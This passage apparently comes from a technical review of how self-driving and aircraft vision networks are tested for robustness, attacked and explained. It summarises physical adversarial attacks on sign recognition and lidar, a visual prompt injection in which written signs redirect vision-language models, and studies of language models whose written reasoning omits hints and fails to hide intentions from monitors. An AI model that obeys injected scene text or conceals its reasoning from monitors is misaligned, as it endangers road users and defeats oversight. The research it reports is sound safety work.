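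Learned world models, a newer kind of simulator, are neural networks that generate what a car's sensors would record next, given what the car does. GAIA-2, which Wayve released in 2025, produces video from several cameras at once and lets engineers set the weather, the road layout and the positions of other road users. Waymo introduced a world model in February 2026 that generates both camera and lidar data, including for rare events such as tornadoes.

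Even if generated scenes look realistic, a driving system may fail in them at a different rate than on real roads, or for different reasons. World models have few real examples of rare events to learn from, so they are likely to be least reliable for those events, which are also the hardest to cover in road testing. If a company trains its world model and its driving model on the same recordings, both may have gaps for the same events. Regulators have started to ask for evidence that a simulator is credible.

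### What it is worth to find no failures

If engineers choose simulated trips at random from the traffic model, the rule of three applies. Three million trips without a crash show, with 95% confidence, that the crash rate in the simulator is below one per million. A guided search gives no such limit, because its trips are not a random sample. If it finds no crashes, the system may be safe or the search may have been poor.

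Engineers can measure how well tests find faults by planting faults in networks and counting how many the tests detect. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, a set of test images detected 44 of 101 deliberately faulty networks. If an engineer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a network has a fault of this kind, and these tests find nothing, that chance falls only to about 36%. With tests that detect 99% of such faults, it would fall to about 1%. Both figures assume that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones.

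## Experiments with bad weather, unfamiliar scenes and altered inputs

Researchers can also measure robustness directly, by disturbing a working network's inputs and recording how much worse its outputs become. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Eramo, Fanni and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of a natural disturbance, raindrops on a camera that make a network misclassify a vehicle, and a deliberate one, graffiti that makes it read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A network that withstands one kind of disturbance may still fail under the other, because only an attacker looks for its weakest point.

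### Artificial corruption

ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, set the pattern for later benchmarks. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and snow, each at five levels of severity, to a standard set of photographs. ResNet-50, a common network at the time, classified about 76% of the original photographs correctly but only about 39% of the corrupted ones.

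Researchers have also tested networks on corrupted driving data. nuScenes-C applies 27 corruptions at five severities to a public collection of driving recordings. Every network receives the same corrupted scenes, and the correct answers are already known. *GraphWorld* (2026) uses nuScenes-C to test a planner.

Artificial weather can be misleading, however. Ghalan and colleagues first tried to model fog with a standard physical formula. The resulting images matched the simulator's fog fairly well, but their steering network reacted far more strongly to these images than to the simulator's.

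### Real fog, rain, snow and darkness

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) instead used photographs taken in real bad weather and at night. Its benchmark has 4,006 images from Swiss roads, split about evenly between fog, night, rain and snow, each with a matching photograph taken on a clear day. Annotators assigned pixels to 19 classes, such as road, car and person, and used the clear photographs to work out what the conditions had hidden. Annotation took an average of 3.3 hours per image.

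The score for each class is the number of pixels that both the network and the annotators assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. If a pedestrian covers 100 pixels and the network marks 100 pixels, 80 of them correctly, the score is 80/120, or 67%. The benchmark reports the average over all classes.

| Network | Training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
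|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | Clear daytime | 45.7% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 41.6% |
| DeepLabv3+ | ACDC | 69.1% | 60.9% | 74.1% | 69.6% | 70.0% |
| HRNet | Clear daytime | 38.4% | 20.6% | 44.8% | 35.1% | 35.3% |
| HRNet | ACDC | 74.7% | 65.3% | 77.7% | 76.3% | 75.0% |

HRNet scored 80.4% on the clear daytime benchmark, so bad weather cut its score by more than half. Training on bad-weather images recovered most of the loss. A version trained on both kinds of image kept its accuracy in good weather, scoring 81.2% in clear conditions and 74.8% on ACDC.

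Networks now depend less on labelled bad-weather images. In 2021, the best method for adapting a network with unlabelled bad-weather images scored 45.7%. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, reached 75.7% with unlabelled images by starting from DINOv3, a large vision network pretrained on web images. Darkness remains difficult. *LiDSeg* (2026) reports a similar overall score after training with labels, but its results are still worst at night.

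These scores do not measure how many pedestrians a network misses. Imprecise outlines can lower them even when the network finds every pedestrian, while overlooking a distant child may barely change them.

### Effects on the planned path

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, tested end-to-end models on recorded drives corrupted at the highest severity. They compared each planned path with the path the car took, and counted how often the plan would have led to a collision within three seconds. The table gives collision rates for five of the models.

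| Model | Clean | Noise | Fog | Snow | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 1.61% | 5.13% | 5.38% | 6.58% | 2.42% |
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.95% | 0.32% | 0.97% | 0.33% |
| DistillDrive | 0.07% | 0.31% | 0.12% | 0.44% | 0.12% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08% | 0.29% | 0.12% | 0.40% | 0.20% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.18% | 0.25% | 0.36% | 0.53% | 0.26% |

Snow raised every model's collision rate by a factor of three to six. The average distance from the true path does not always reflect this increase. For CoIRL-AD, it barely changed in snow, from 0.63 to 0.64 metres, while the collision rate almost tripled. The models were tested on recorded drives, in which the car does not follow the model's plan and the model never has to recover from its own mistakes, so these figures are not crash rates for a car driven by the model.

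Better planner designs reduce the effect of bad weather but do not eliminate it. The planner in *GraphWorld* has an average collision rate of 0.08% on clean data and 0.16–0.17% in artificial snow, rain and fog. An older planner, SparseDrive, has a rate of 0.30–0.36% in the same conditions.

Fang and colleagues also let the models adapt while driving. Their method adjusts about 0.1% of a network's parameters so that its perception becomes more confident and its earlier predictions of the car's position match where the car went. Under heavy noise, this reversed an average of 30% of the increase in collision rate. But when they adapted UniAD using only the position signal, with the method's safeguards against unstable updates still in place, it collided slightly more often than with no adaptation. Adaptation also means the network on the road is no longer exactly the one engineers tested.

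### Unfamiliar appearance and unfamiliar scenes

A drive in the rain often differs from the training data in its roads and traffic as well as its weather. In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by repainting 2,304 real scenes with an image generator. They used ten styles, such as heavy snow, sunset and an old photograph, and kept the layout almost unchanged, so a good path in the original scene was still good in the repainted one.

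Three end-to-end planners lost 5.8–10.1% of their driving score when only the scene's appearance changed. Training on five of the ten visual styles reduced the loss on the other five to 3.1–5.3%. Using DINOv3 with fixed weights as the planner's image-processing component reduced it to 1% or less.

In a test with a smaller version of DINOv3, the loss was 2.2% with fixed weights and 7.5% when the team trained the whole network on driving data. Training on driving data apparently made the network rely on details of appearance that did not carry over to new styles.

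The method helped less with difficult scenes. On a separate test of 244 demanding real scenes and 4,164 synthetic ones, the original planners scored 25–45 points out of 100, compared with about 85 on the standard test. DINOv3 raised their scores only to 30–47. The two tests use different procedures, so the gap between them does not measure only the effect of unfamiliar scenes, but the low scores show that a network can plan badly even if its perception works equally well in any weather.

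### Whether more sensors help

Cameras, lidar and radar have different weaknesses. A camera needs light and contrast. Lidar supplies its own light, but fog, rain and snow scatter it. Radar passes through fog well because its waves are much longer than the droplets are wide, but it gives a coarser picture of an object's shape.

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, model the loss of lidar points in bad weather with a simple formula. The chance that a point at distance d survives is

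e^(−αd)

where α is larger in worse weather. If half the points survive at 20 metres, a quarter survive at 40 metres and an eighth at 60. Distant objects therefore fade first, although a fast car needs to detect them early.

Combining sensors makes detection more robust on average. Dong and colleagues (2023), who introduced nuScenes-C, found that detectors using both lidar and cameras were more robust than those using one sensor, and that camera-only detectors were especially vulnerable to image corruption. Bijelic and colleagues (2020) improved detection in real fog by combining several sensors, including radar, in a model trained only on clear-weather data.

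A second sensor does not always work as a backup. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) found that most detectors that combine lidar and camera data failed when the lidar was disrupted. Some designs look for objects in the lidar data first and use the camera only to refine the result, so they cannot recover an object that the lidar misses. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested five detectors with ten kinds of corruption, including misaligned sensors, and found that robustness depended on both the kind of corruption and how the detector combined its data.

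### A real car on a public street

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested two driving systems with 72 kinds of artificial disturbance. One system was a steering network similar to NVIDIA's early example. The other found obstacles by grouping nearby lidar points, without a neural network. The researchers first applied the disturbances to recordings, then used those that ran fast enough in a Volkswagen Passat, which drove past parked vehicles on a public street at 20 kilometres per hour.

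Errors on the recordings were a poor predictor of performance on the road. For the steering network, the correlation between average error and failure rate was 0.56. Counting each strength of a disturbance separately, none of the five disturbances with the largest errors on the recordings was among the five with the highest failure rates on the road. Strong pixelation caused a small average error but made the car steer too sharply and fail 72% of the way along the route.

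The lidar system had a similar problem. One kind of random noise left 94% of its detections intact on average, yet a drive with that noise ended in a collision. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw vehicles briefly disappear from the detections and reappear, which may have prevented the planner from settling on a path.

The researchers then retrained the steering network with one artificially disturbed copy of each training image and tested it in real mud, raindrops, glare and wet conditions. The original network failed in 11 of 12 drives, while the retrained one completed all 12 and also drove slightly more accurately in normal conditions.

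Twelve successes are still weak evidence of safety. Even if the drives were independent, a network that fails on 22% of them would have a 5% chance of completing all 12. The team also trained and tested on the same street, although in different seasons.

The raindrop results show why tests with artificial inputs need to be checked against tests with real ones. The original network completed its route with artificial raindrops at full strength but failed all three drives with real raindrops. The drives with real raindrops used a longer route, which may account for part of the difference.

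### The attacker's problem

To create an adversarial example, an attacker looks for a small change δ to an image x that makes the network's answer as wrong as possible. If L is the loss and y is the correct label, the attacker's problem is to

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), where no pixel value changes by more than ε

Unlike training, an attack leaves the weights alone and changes the image instead.

Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a network's score. Suppose the score near some image is a weighted sum of 39,600 pixel values, with weights of equal size. An attacker who moves every value by one brightness level in the harmful direction changes the score about 200 times as much as random changes of that size typically would. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixel values.

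A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and can use them to calculate how to change the input to cause an error. In a black-box attack, the weights are secret, so the attacker often designs the change on a substitute network and relies on it also working on the real one.

A digital attacker changes the numbers that reach the network. In a car, this usually requires access to its electronics, and someone with that access may have easier ways to cause harm. A physical attacker changes the scene, for example with a sticker. The change has to work at many distances and angles and in different light, so researchers design it to maximise the network's average loss over these conditions.

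### Signs, road markings and false objects

Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A network given cropped pictures of signs classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all the photographs taken from fixed positions and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The test did not require the network to find the sign in the scene, which a self-driving car must do first.

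Other researchers altered the road surface. Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported in 2019 that a few small stickers on the ground could make a Tesla on Autopilot steer into the opposite lane. Sato and colleagues (2021) designed a patch that looks like dirt on the road and tested it on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system whose weights they knew. In 80 scenarios based on recorded drives, the attack succeeded more than 97% of the time and took about 0.9 seconds on average, less than a typical driver's reaction time.

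An attacker can also make a driving system detect objects that aren't there. Nassi and colleagues showed in 2020 that a Tesla could slow down for a projected image of a person. Cao and colleagues (2019) studied laser pulses that create false lidar points. Using laboratory measurements of the laser and simulation, they made Baidu's Apollo software detect an obstacle close ahead in about 75% of attempts.

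Sensor fusion did not stop every attack. In 2021, Cao and colleagues designed objects whose shape hid them from both camera and lidar detection, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in tests based on real driving scenes. Because one object can fool both sensors, they cannot be assumed to fail independently.

### Tests on commercial cars

Attacks that often succeed against research networks may not work as well against cars on sale. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. Each attack used a sticker to keep the car from detecting a stop sign or a speed limit sign. The researchers designed the stickers on two substitute networks because the manufacturers' networks were secret.

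Only 2 of 30 combinations of attack, substitute network, car and sign worked, a success rate of 6.7%. The attacks had averaged 51.6% when the original researchers tried them on unfamiliar networks. Both successes hid a stop sign from the same car, and each worked in all three attempts. So commercial systems can be vulnerable, but an attack on one car may not work on another.

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason for the failures. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after it disappeared, until they had passed its location. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work every time the car could detect it. An attack that works 90% of the time at each of ten independent chances for detection hides the sign on only 35% of drives. When the team applied this requirement to attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50–90%, some of those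 rates fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the weights.

Memory has the opposite effect on false signs. An attack with a 10% chance of success on each of ten attempts has a 65% chance of creating at least one false sign that the car then remembers.

The results do not fully fit this explanation. Both successful attacks were on a car that remembers stop signs, but every attack failed on the one car without this memory. Differences between the substitute networks and the real ones may therefore have mattered more. The tests also took place at 5 mph in sunny weather, so they do not show how the attacks would perform at normal speeds or at night.

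Earlier tests had found vulnerable cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes signs that consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. In 2020, researchers at McAfee made a 2016 Tesla read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph by sticking a small piece of tape on it. A newer version of the camera system was not fooled by the tape.

There is no well-documented case of someone using an adversarial pattern to cause a crash on a public road. People have disrupted robotaxis by simpler means, such as placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The absence of known attacks is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because an investigator might mistake an attack for an ordinary recognition error.

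### Vision-language models and aircraft cameras

A model that reads text in a scene may also follow it as an instruction. In work presented in 2026, Burbano and colleagues placed signs with misleading commands in images given to vision-language models. The attack succeeded in roughly 80% of driving tests and about two thirds of tests in which a model chose an emergency landing site for a drone. The attack does not require a carefully calculated pixel pattern, and the sign may look merely odd to a person.

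Natural disturbances do not always affect these models much. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) describes a driving model that combines cameras with other sensors. Moderate artificial darkness raised its average path error only from 0.39 to 0.40 metres and left its collision rate at 0.14%. The paper also reports that adaptation halved path errors under corruption and cut collisions by 31%, but the model had adapted to part of the test data beforehand, an advantage a car would not have in unexpected weather.

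Attacks on aircraft vision have mostly taken place in simulation. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) applied adaptive stress testing to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They searched for sequences of small image disturbances, which test a controller better than a single misleading image because the aircraft can often correct one wrong steering command.

### Training against attacks

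Adversarial training is the most established defence. At each step, the training program first attacks the network and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. In mathematical terms, it looks for the weights that

minimise the average of [ the largest L(f(x + δ), y) over all allowed changes δ ]

The program cannot find the largest loss exactly, so it uses a short search, which makes training take several times longer. A network that resists this search may still be vulnerable to a better one. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences of various kinds and broke six completely and one partly, because those defences had made attacks harder to calculate without making the network robust.

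RobustBench, a public ranking that began in 2020, therefore tests defences with a standard set of strong attacks. Its best-known test uses small photographs in ten categories and lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to eight brightness levels out of 255. The following table compares an undefended network, a record-setting 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, and a network from the verification competition. The competition network was produced by certified training, which uses bound propagation to make robustness easier to prove.

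| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 95% | About 0% |
| Adversarial | 93.7% | 73.7%, measured with attacks |
| Certified | 57% | 35%, proved |

Adversarial training preserves much more accuracy on ordinary images, but a stronger attack could lower its measured accuracy under attack, whereas proved accuracy would not fall. On larger photographs in 1,000 categories, a leading network from 2023 was 78.9% accurate on ordinary images and 59.6% under attacks that changed pixels by up to four brightness levels.

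Some of the remaining errors in this test may be unavoidable. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would label only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some changes make the original label wrong.

These figures apply to a particular size and kind of change, and none of them measures driving safety. Fog can alter every pixel by far more than eight levels, and a sticker can alter a few pixels completely.

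### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing can provide a robustness guarantee for networks too large for ordinary verification. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard form of this guarantee in 2019. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value, runs the network on every copy, and outputs the most common answer.

Suppose that the network gives this answer on a share p of all possible noisy copies. As in the sphere theorem, Φ⁻¹(p) expresses that share as a number of standard deviations. Changing the original image by a distance of σ can lower this number by at most 1, and the answer keeps its majority while the number stays above 0. The output therefore cannot change within a radius of

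R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. An attacker who spreads a change of this size evenly over 39,600 values can move each by about 1.5 brightness levels.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes objects harder to recognise. For photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images.

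The program also has to estimate p from a sample. Even if the network gives the same answer for all 100,000 noisy copies in a sample, this shows with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993. That limits the radius to about 1.9 when σ is 0.5. Certifying ten camera images a second this way would require a million network runs per second.

The radius is also small compared with many physical changes. A sticker that covers 100 pixels and changes each pixel's three colour values by half the full range moves the image a distance of about 8.7, which is outside both guarantees.

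## Tests of whether explanations of networks can be relied on

A network can pass all of these tests for a reason that fails elsewhere. For example, it might stop at red lights only because it has learned to stop when the car in front does. Testing reveals this only if someone tries a red light with no car in front. Explanation methods are meant to show what an output depends on, so that engineers know where to look for such problems. These methods nearly always produce a plausible explanation, so researchers have had to devise separate experiments to check whether it is correct.

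### Who needs an explanation

Suppose a car brakes hard on an empty road. The developer wants to know what in the scene caused the braking and how to fix it. An explanation method that is sometimes wrong is still useful here, because the developer can change the suspected cause and run the network again.

A certifier has to judge how the network will behave in situations that have not happened yet, and an explanation of one braking event helps little with this. The certifier needs explanations that hold over a range of inputs, and evidence that the method producing them works.

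A plausible but false explanation does the most harm when the person relying on it has no time to check it, as with a driver or pilot who must immediately accept or override the network's action.

An accident investigator has plenty of time, but only the data that the vehicle recorded. An investigator who has the sensor data and the exact version of the network can rerun the event with the suspected cause removed. A heat map or written reason saved at the time is weaker evidence unless someone has shown that it reflects what the network computed.

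### How attribution methods assign credit

The simplest attribution method uses the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when one input changes slightly. For an image, the gradients form a heat map. But an important input can have a gradient of zero. Suppose a braking score is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is the size of an obstacle. The score rises from 0 to 1 as x increases from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the score is 1 only because of the obstacle.

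Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line between them. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the score of input i as

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the braking example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. The scores of all the inputs always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

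The result depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, x_i − x′_i is zero for every black pixel, so those pixels score zero even if they belong to the dark coat that the network used to recognise a pedestrian.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the players are the n inputs, and v(S) is the network's output when it has only the inputs in the set S. The score of input i is

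φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This is the average amount that input i adds, over all the orders in which the inputs could arrive. Suppose a braking score is 0 with no information, 4 with only the brake lights of the car ahead, 2 with only the shrinking distance, and 10 with both. The brake lights add 4 if they come first and 8 if they come second, so they score 6. The distance scores 4.

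Calculating the scores exactly for n inputs requires 2^n sets of inputs. That is 32 sets for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but an image has far too many inputs for an exact calculation, so programs such as SHAP estimate the scores from samples. These programs must also replace the missing inputs with other values, and the choice of values affects the scores much as a baseline does.

### Heat maps of networks with random weights

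If a heat map shows what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which leave nothing meaningful to learn. They compared the resulting heat maps with those from normally trained networks, by eye and with several similarity measures.

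Randomizing the network's later layers changed the maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, a popular method that highlights regions, but hardly changed those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. A simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network, produced pictures similar to the maps that hardly changed. An engineer who sees the outline of a pedestrian in such a map may conclude that the network found the pedestrian, when the outline comes from the photograph.

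Maps made with integrated gradients still resembled the object after randomisation, partly because the formula multiplies each gradient by the input. Sundararajan and Taly replied that the maps looked similar because they had been drawn without the plus and minus signs of the scores. With the signs included, the maps from before and after randomisation differed clearly.

Binder and colleagues objected to the test in 2023. A partly randomised network still passes on much of the information from its earlier layers, so a good map need not change completely, and the similarity measures give better scores to methods with noisy maps. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence for a method. The case against Guided Backpropagation is firmer, because Nie, Zhang and Patel showed mathematically in 2018 that it partly reconstructs the input image.

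### Heat maps that a tiny change can alter

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, used the methods of adversarial attacks to look for small changes to a photograph that altered the network's heat map but not its answer. When they changed pixels at random by eight brightness levels, the heat maps before and after shared, on average, less than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels. Deliberate changes of as little as two levels altered the heat maps more.

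The instability may come from the network rather than the explanation method. A gradient map correctly shows the slope of the network's output, and in many networks that slope changes abruptly from one image to the next. Dombrowski and colleagues traced the problem to this curvature in 2019 and showed that smoothing the network makes its maps harder to manipulate. Counting shared pixels can also exaggerate the difference between two maps, since the highest scores can move around within the same object. But ordinary camera noise changes pixels too, so a single heat map from a recorded accident is still poor evidence.

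### What attribution scores cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. In a network with one input, for example, completeness forces the score to be f(x) − f(x′), whatever the method. If the input is the car's speed and its score is +3, the output is 3 higher than at the baseline speed, but it could rise, stay the same or fall if the car went slightly faster.

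The theorems extend this to methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear means that the scores for the sum of two networks are the sums of their scores. An engineer might use such scores to decide whether a small change in one input affects the output. For flexible classes of model, including neural networks, the chance of detecting a real effect and the chance of correctly ruling out an absent one add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than tossing a coin.

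In defense of these methods, a trained network may be far from the worst case. The methods also compare an input with a baseline and were never meant to describe small changes. But a developer or investigator usually wants to know what would have happened if the scene had been slightly different. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating that question exactly and answering it by running the network on altered inputs.

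In 2017, NVIDIA's engineers tested an explanation of a steering network by altering the network's input images. They used an attribution method to mark the parts of road images that seemed to matter, mostly lane markings, road edges and other cars, and then shifted only those parts sideways. The steering changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image, while shifting only the background had much less effect. These results, rather than the heat maps themselves, were the evidence that the network relied on the marked parts.

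### Explanations that come with a proof

Formal explanations avoid guesswork by proving that part of the input is sufficient for the output. Joao Marques-Silva and others developed this approach from logic. A set of features S is sufficient for the output f(x) if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that agrees with x on S

A program can find such a set with a verifier:

1. Start with every feature fixed at its actual value.
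2. Release one feature, and ask the verifier whether any values of the released features could change the output.
3. If not, leave the feature free. If so, fix it again.
4. Repeat for every other feature.

No feature in the remaining set can be dropped without losing the guarantee, but one decision can have several such sets. Suppose a car brakes if there is a pedestrian ahead, or if the light is red and the car is near the junction. When all three conditions hold, "pedestrian" is a sufficient explanation, and so is "red light and near the junction". The order in which the program releases the features determines which explanation it finds. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a version that instead minimises a chosen quantity, such as the number of features.

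Marques-Silva and Huang also used these proofs to find errors in Shapley scores. They constructed small classifiers in which a feature that appears in no minimal explanation gets a higher score than a feature that appears in every one.

VeriX, which Wu, Wu and Barrett presented in 2023, applies the idea to images. It releases the pixels that seem least important first, and lets each released pixel vary only by a limited amount. One of its examples is TaxiNet, the network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. Because TaxiNet outputs a distance and not a label, the proof guarantees that the estimate changes by no more than a set tolerance. The resulting explanations included the distant part of the taxiway's centre line, where a person would look.

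Computing a formal explanation requires solving one verification problem per feature. TaxiNet's images have only about 1,500 pixels, but at one second per problem an explanation would take 25 minutes. Reusing results between related problems, as Elsaleh and colleagues did, at best nearly halves such times. Formal explanations could help an investigator or a certifier of a small network, but they are too slow for a pilot. They may also be hard to interpret, since a scattered set of pixels may be provably sufficient but mean nothing to a person.

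### Driving models that write their reasons

A vision-language-action model processes camera images and produces both text and a path for the car. The text looks like the explanation a passenger or investigator would want. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes a short "chain of causation" linking a driving decision to its causes in the scene, then plans the next six seconds. Training with rewards made the text and path 37% more consistent, by NVIDIA's own measure.

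NVIDIA's current model for developers, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters. NVIDIA presents the model's text as a way to tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action, and also feeds the text into its safety-validation process. Both uses assume that the text reflects how the model chose the path.

Alpamayo's design does not guarantee that the path it draws depends on the reason it states. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part of the model that draws the path has access to the internal values for the images, the car's recent motion, and the text. It can therefore use the images directly and bypass the stated reason.

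### Changing the stated reason

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the text of four driving models before the models produced a path. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless characters, or reversed the decision in it, for example from nudging left around a truck to nudging right. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, because any change of wording can move the path slightly. For comparison, they blanked the camera input.

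The table shows how far each edit moved the path, on average, for three of the models on the same real driving events. The last column shows how often the car's unedited path ended on the side the text named.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Path matched stated direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
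| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text usually describes the path correctly but has little influence on it. Deleting the text changes the path more than reversing its meaning does. The most likely explanation is that the model derives both the text and the path from the same images. In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, rewriting the decision in the text moved the path 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. This was the largest such effect in the study, but the direction stated in the text predicted the path no better than a coin toss.

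The direction test may be too strict because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the side on which the path ended. On a bend, a car could nudge left within its lane and still finish to the right. A small response to a false reason is not necessarily a safety problem, since a car should not swerve into a truck because of one wrong sentence, but it is a problem for anyone who treats the sentence as the cause of the manoeuvre. The version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested had not received the reward training that NVIDIA credits with improving consistency, but Alpamayo 1.5 had.

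They also used an image editor to remove the object that the text named as important. The new text no longer mentioned the object, which suggests the text depends on the images. But the new path did not always match the new text.

### Driving without the reasons

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the same model with different kinds of information missing. They scored the planned paths over three seconds on a 100-point scale.

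| Information available to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Cameras, the car's motion and route, written reasoning | 92.6 |
| Cameras, the car's motion and route | 92.6 |
| The car's motion and route only | 92.9 |
| Cameras and written reasoning only | 54.6 |

Neither the written reasoning nor the camera images improved the score. The models had learned to continue the car's recent motion. When Song and colleagues mirrored the record of that motion, so that a left drift became a right drift, the models' planned path followed the mirrored record. In every case they inspected, the written reasoning still supported the correct direction. Replacing the stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene lowered the score only from 92.6 to 92.4.

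These results partly reflect a weakness in the benchmark. Most cars keep moving as they were over three seconds, so a model can score well without camera input. But a developer who relied on the score and the fluent text would not have noticed that the model was hardly using its cameras.

Good answers about a scene do not guarantee good driving either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,285 questions that test whether a model can distinguish objects that affect a car from those that are merely visible. At a green light, for example, the light is a cause of the car's motion, a pedestrian at the kerb could become one, and a van parked to the side is irrelevant. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Across the models, scores did not correlate significantly with the accuracy of the planned paths.

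### Training for better reasons

Developers are trying to close the gap with training. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a critic model that looks for contradictions between the camera images, the written reasoning and the action. Rewarding a driving model for avoiding these contradictions improved both its consistency and its robustness to unfamiliar scenes. However, consistency is easier to measure than causation, and AutoVLA shows that a model's reasoning can be consistent with its actions while doing little to cause them.

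Pavone and Ivanovic (2026), in *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits*, describe a similar method for Alpamayo 2 Edge, a 2-billion-parameter version small enough to run in a car. Another model scores the quality of its written reasons, and the scores serve as rewards. To save time, Alpamayo 2 Edge writes reasons only when they are needed, so an investigator might find none for a crash that began as routine driving.

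### Written reasoning in other language models

Driving models share this weakness with language models in general. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, and accuracy fell by up to 36%, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic included hints to the answer in questions. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning disclosed this only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

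Written reasoning seems more reliable when a model cannot do the task without it. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide their intentions from a monitor when a task required long reasoning. Many networks can steer around a parked van without producing any text, but a rare situation that takes several steps to work out might require written reasoning. Tests on ordinary traffic may therefore understate how much the text matters in such situations.

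### Looking inside driving networks

Mechanistic interpretability studies the values inside a network instead of relying on its text. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a list of internal values x as

x ≈ Dz

where the columns of D are fixed patterns and z says how much of each to use, with most entries zero. Each pattern is called a feature. Researchers guess its meaning from the scenes that activate it most, then test the guess by turning the feature up or down.

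Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, applied this to a small planner with one front camera. The features formed four groups that matched left turns, right turns, slow driving and fast driving. From these groups alone, they could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether the route went left, right or straight. The planner receives the route as an input, which makes this result less impressive. In a better test, they used an image editor to change a green light to red. Particular features responded, and in one example the planned path changed from driving on to stopping.

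They then amplified the features that responded to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians to see if the planner would brake. The effect on braking had the expected sign in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.17. Many of these features therefore indicated a red light without strongly causing braking. All the tests used recorded data, so none shows what happens when a changed feature affects a moving car.

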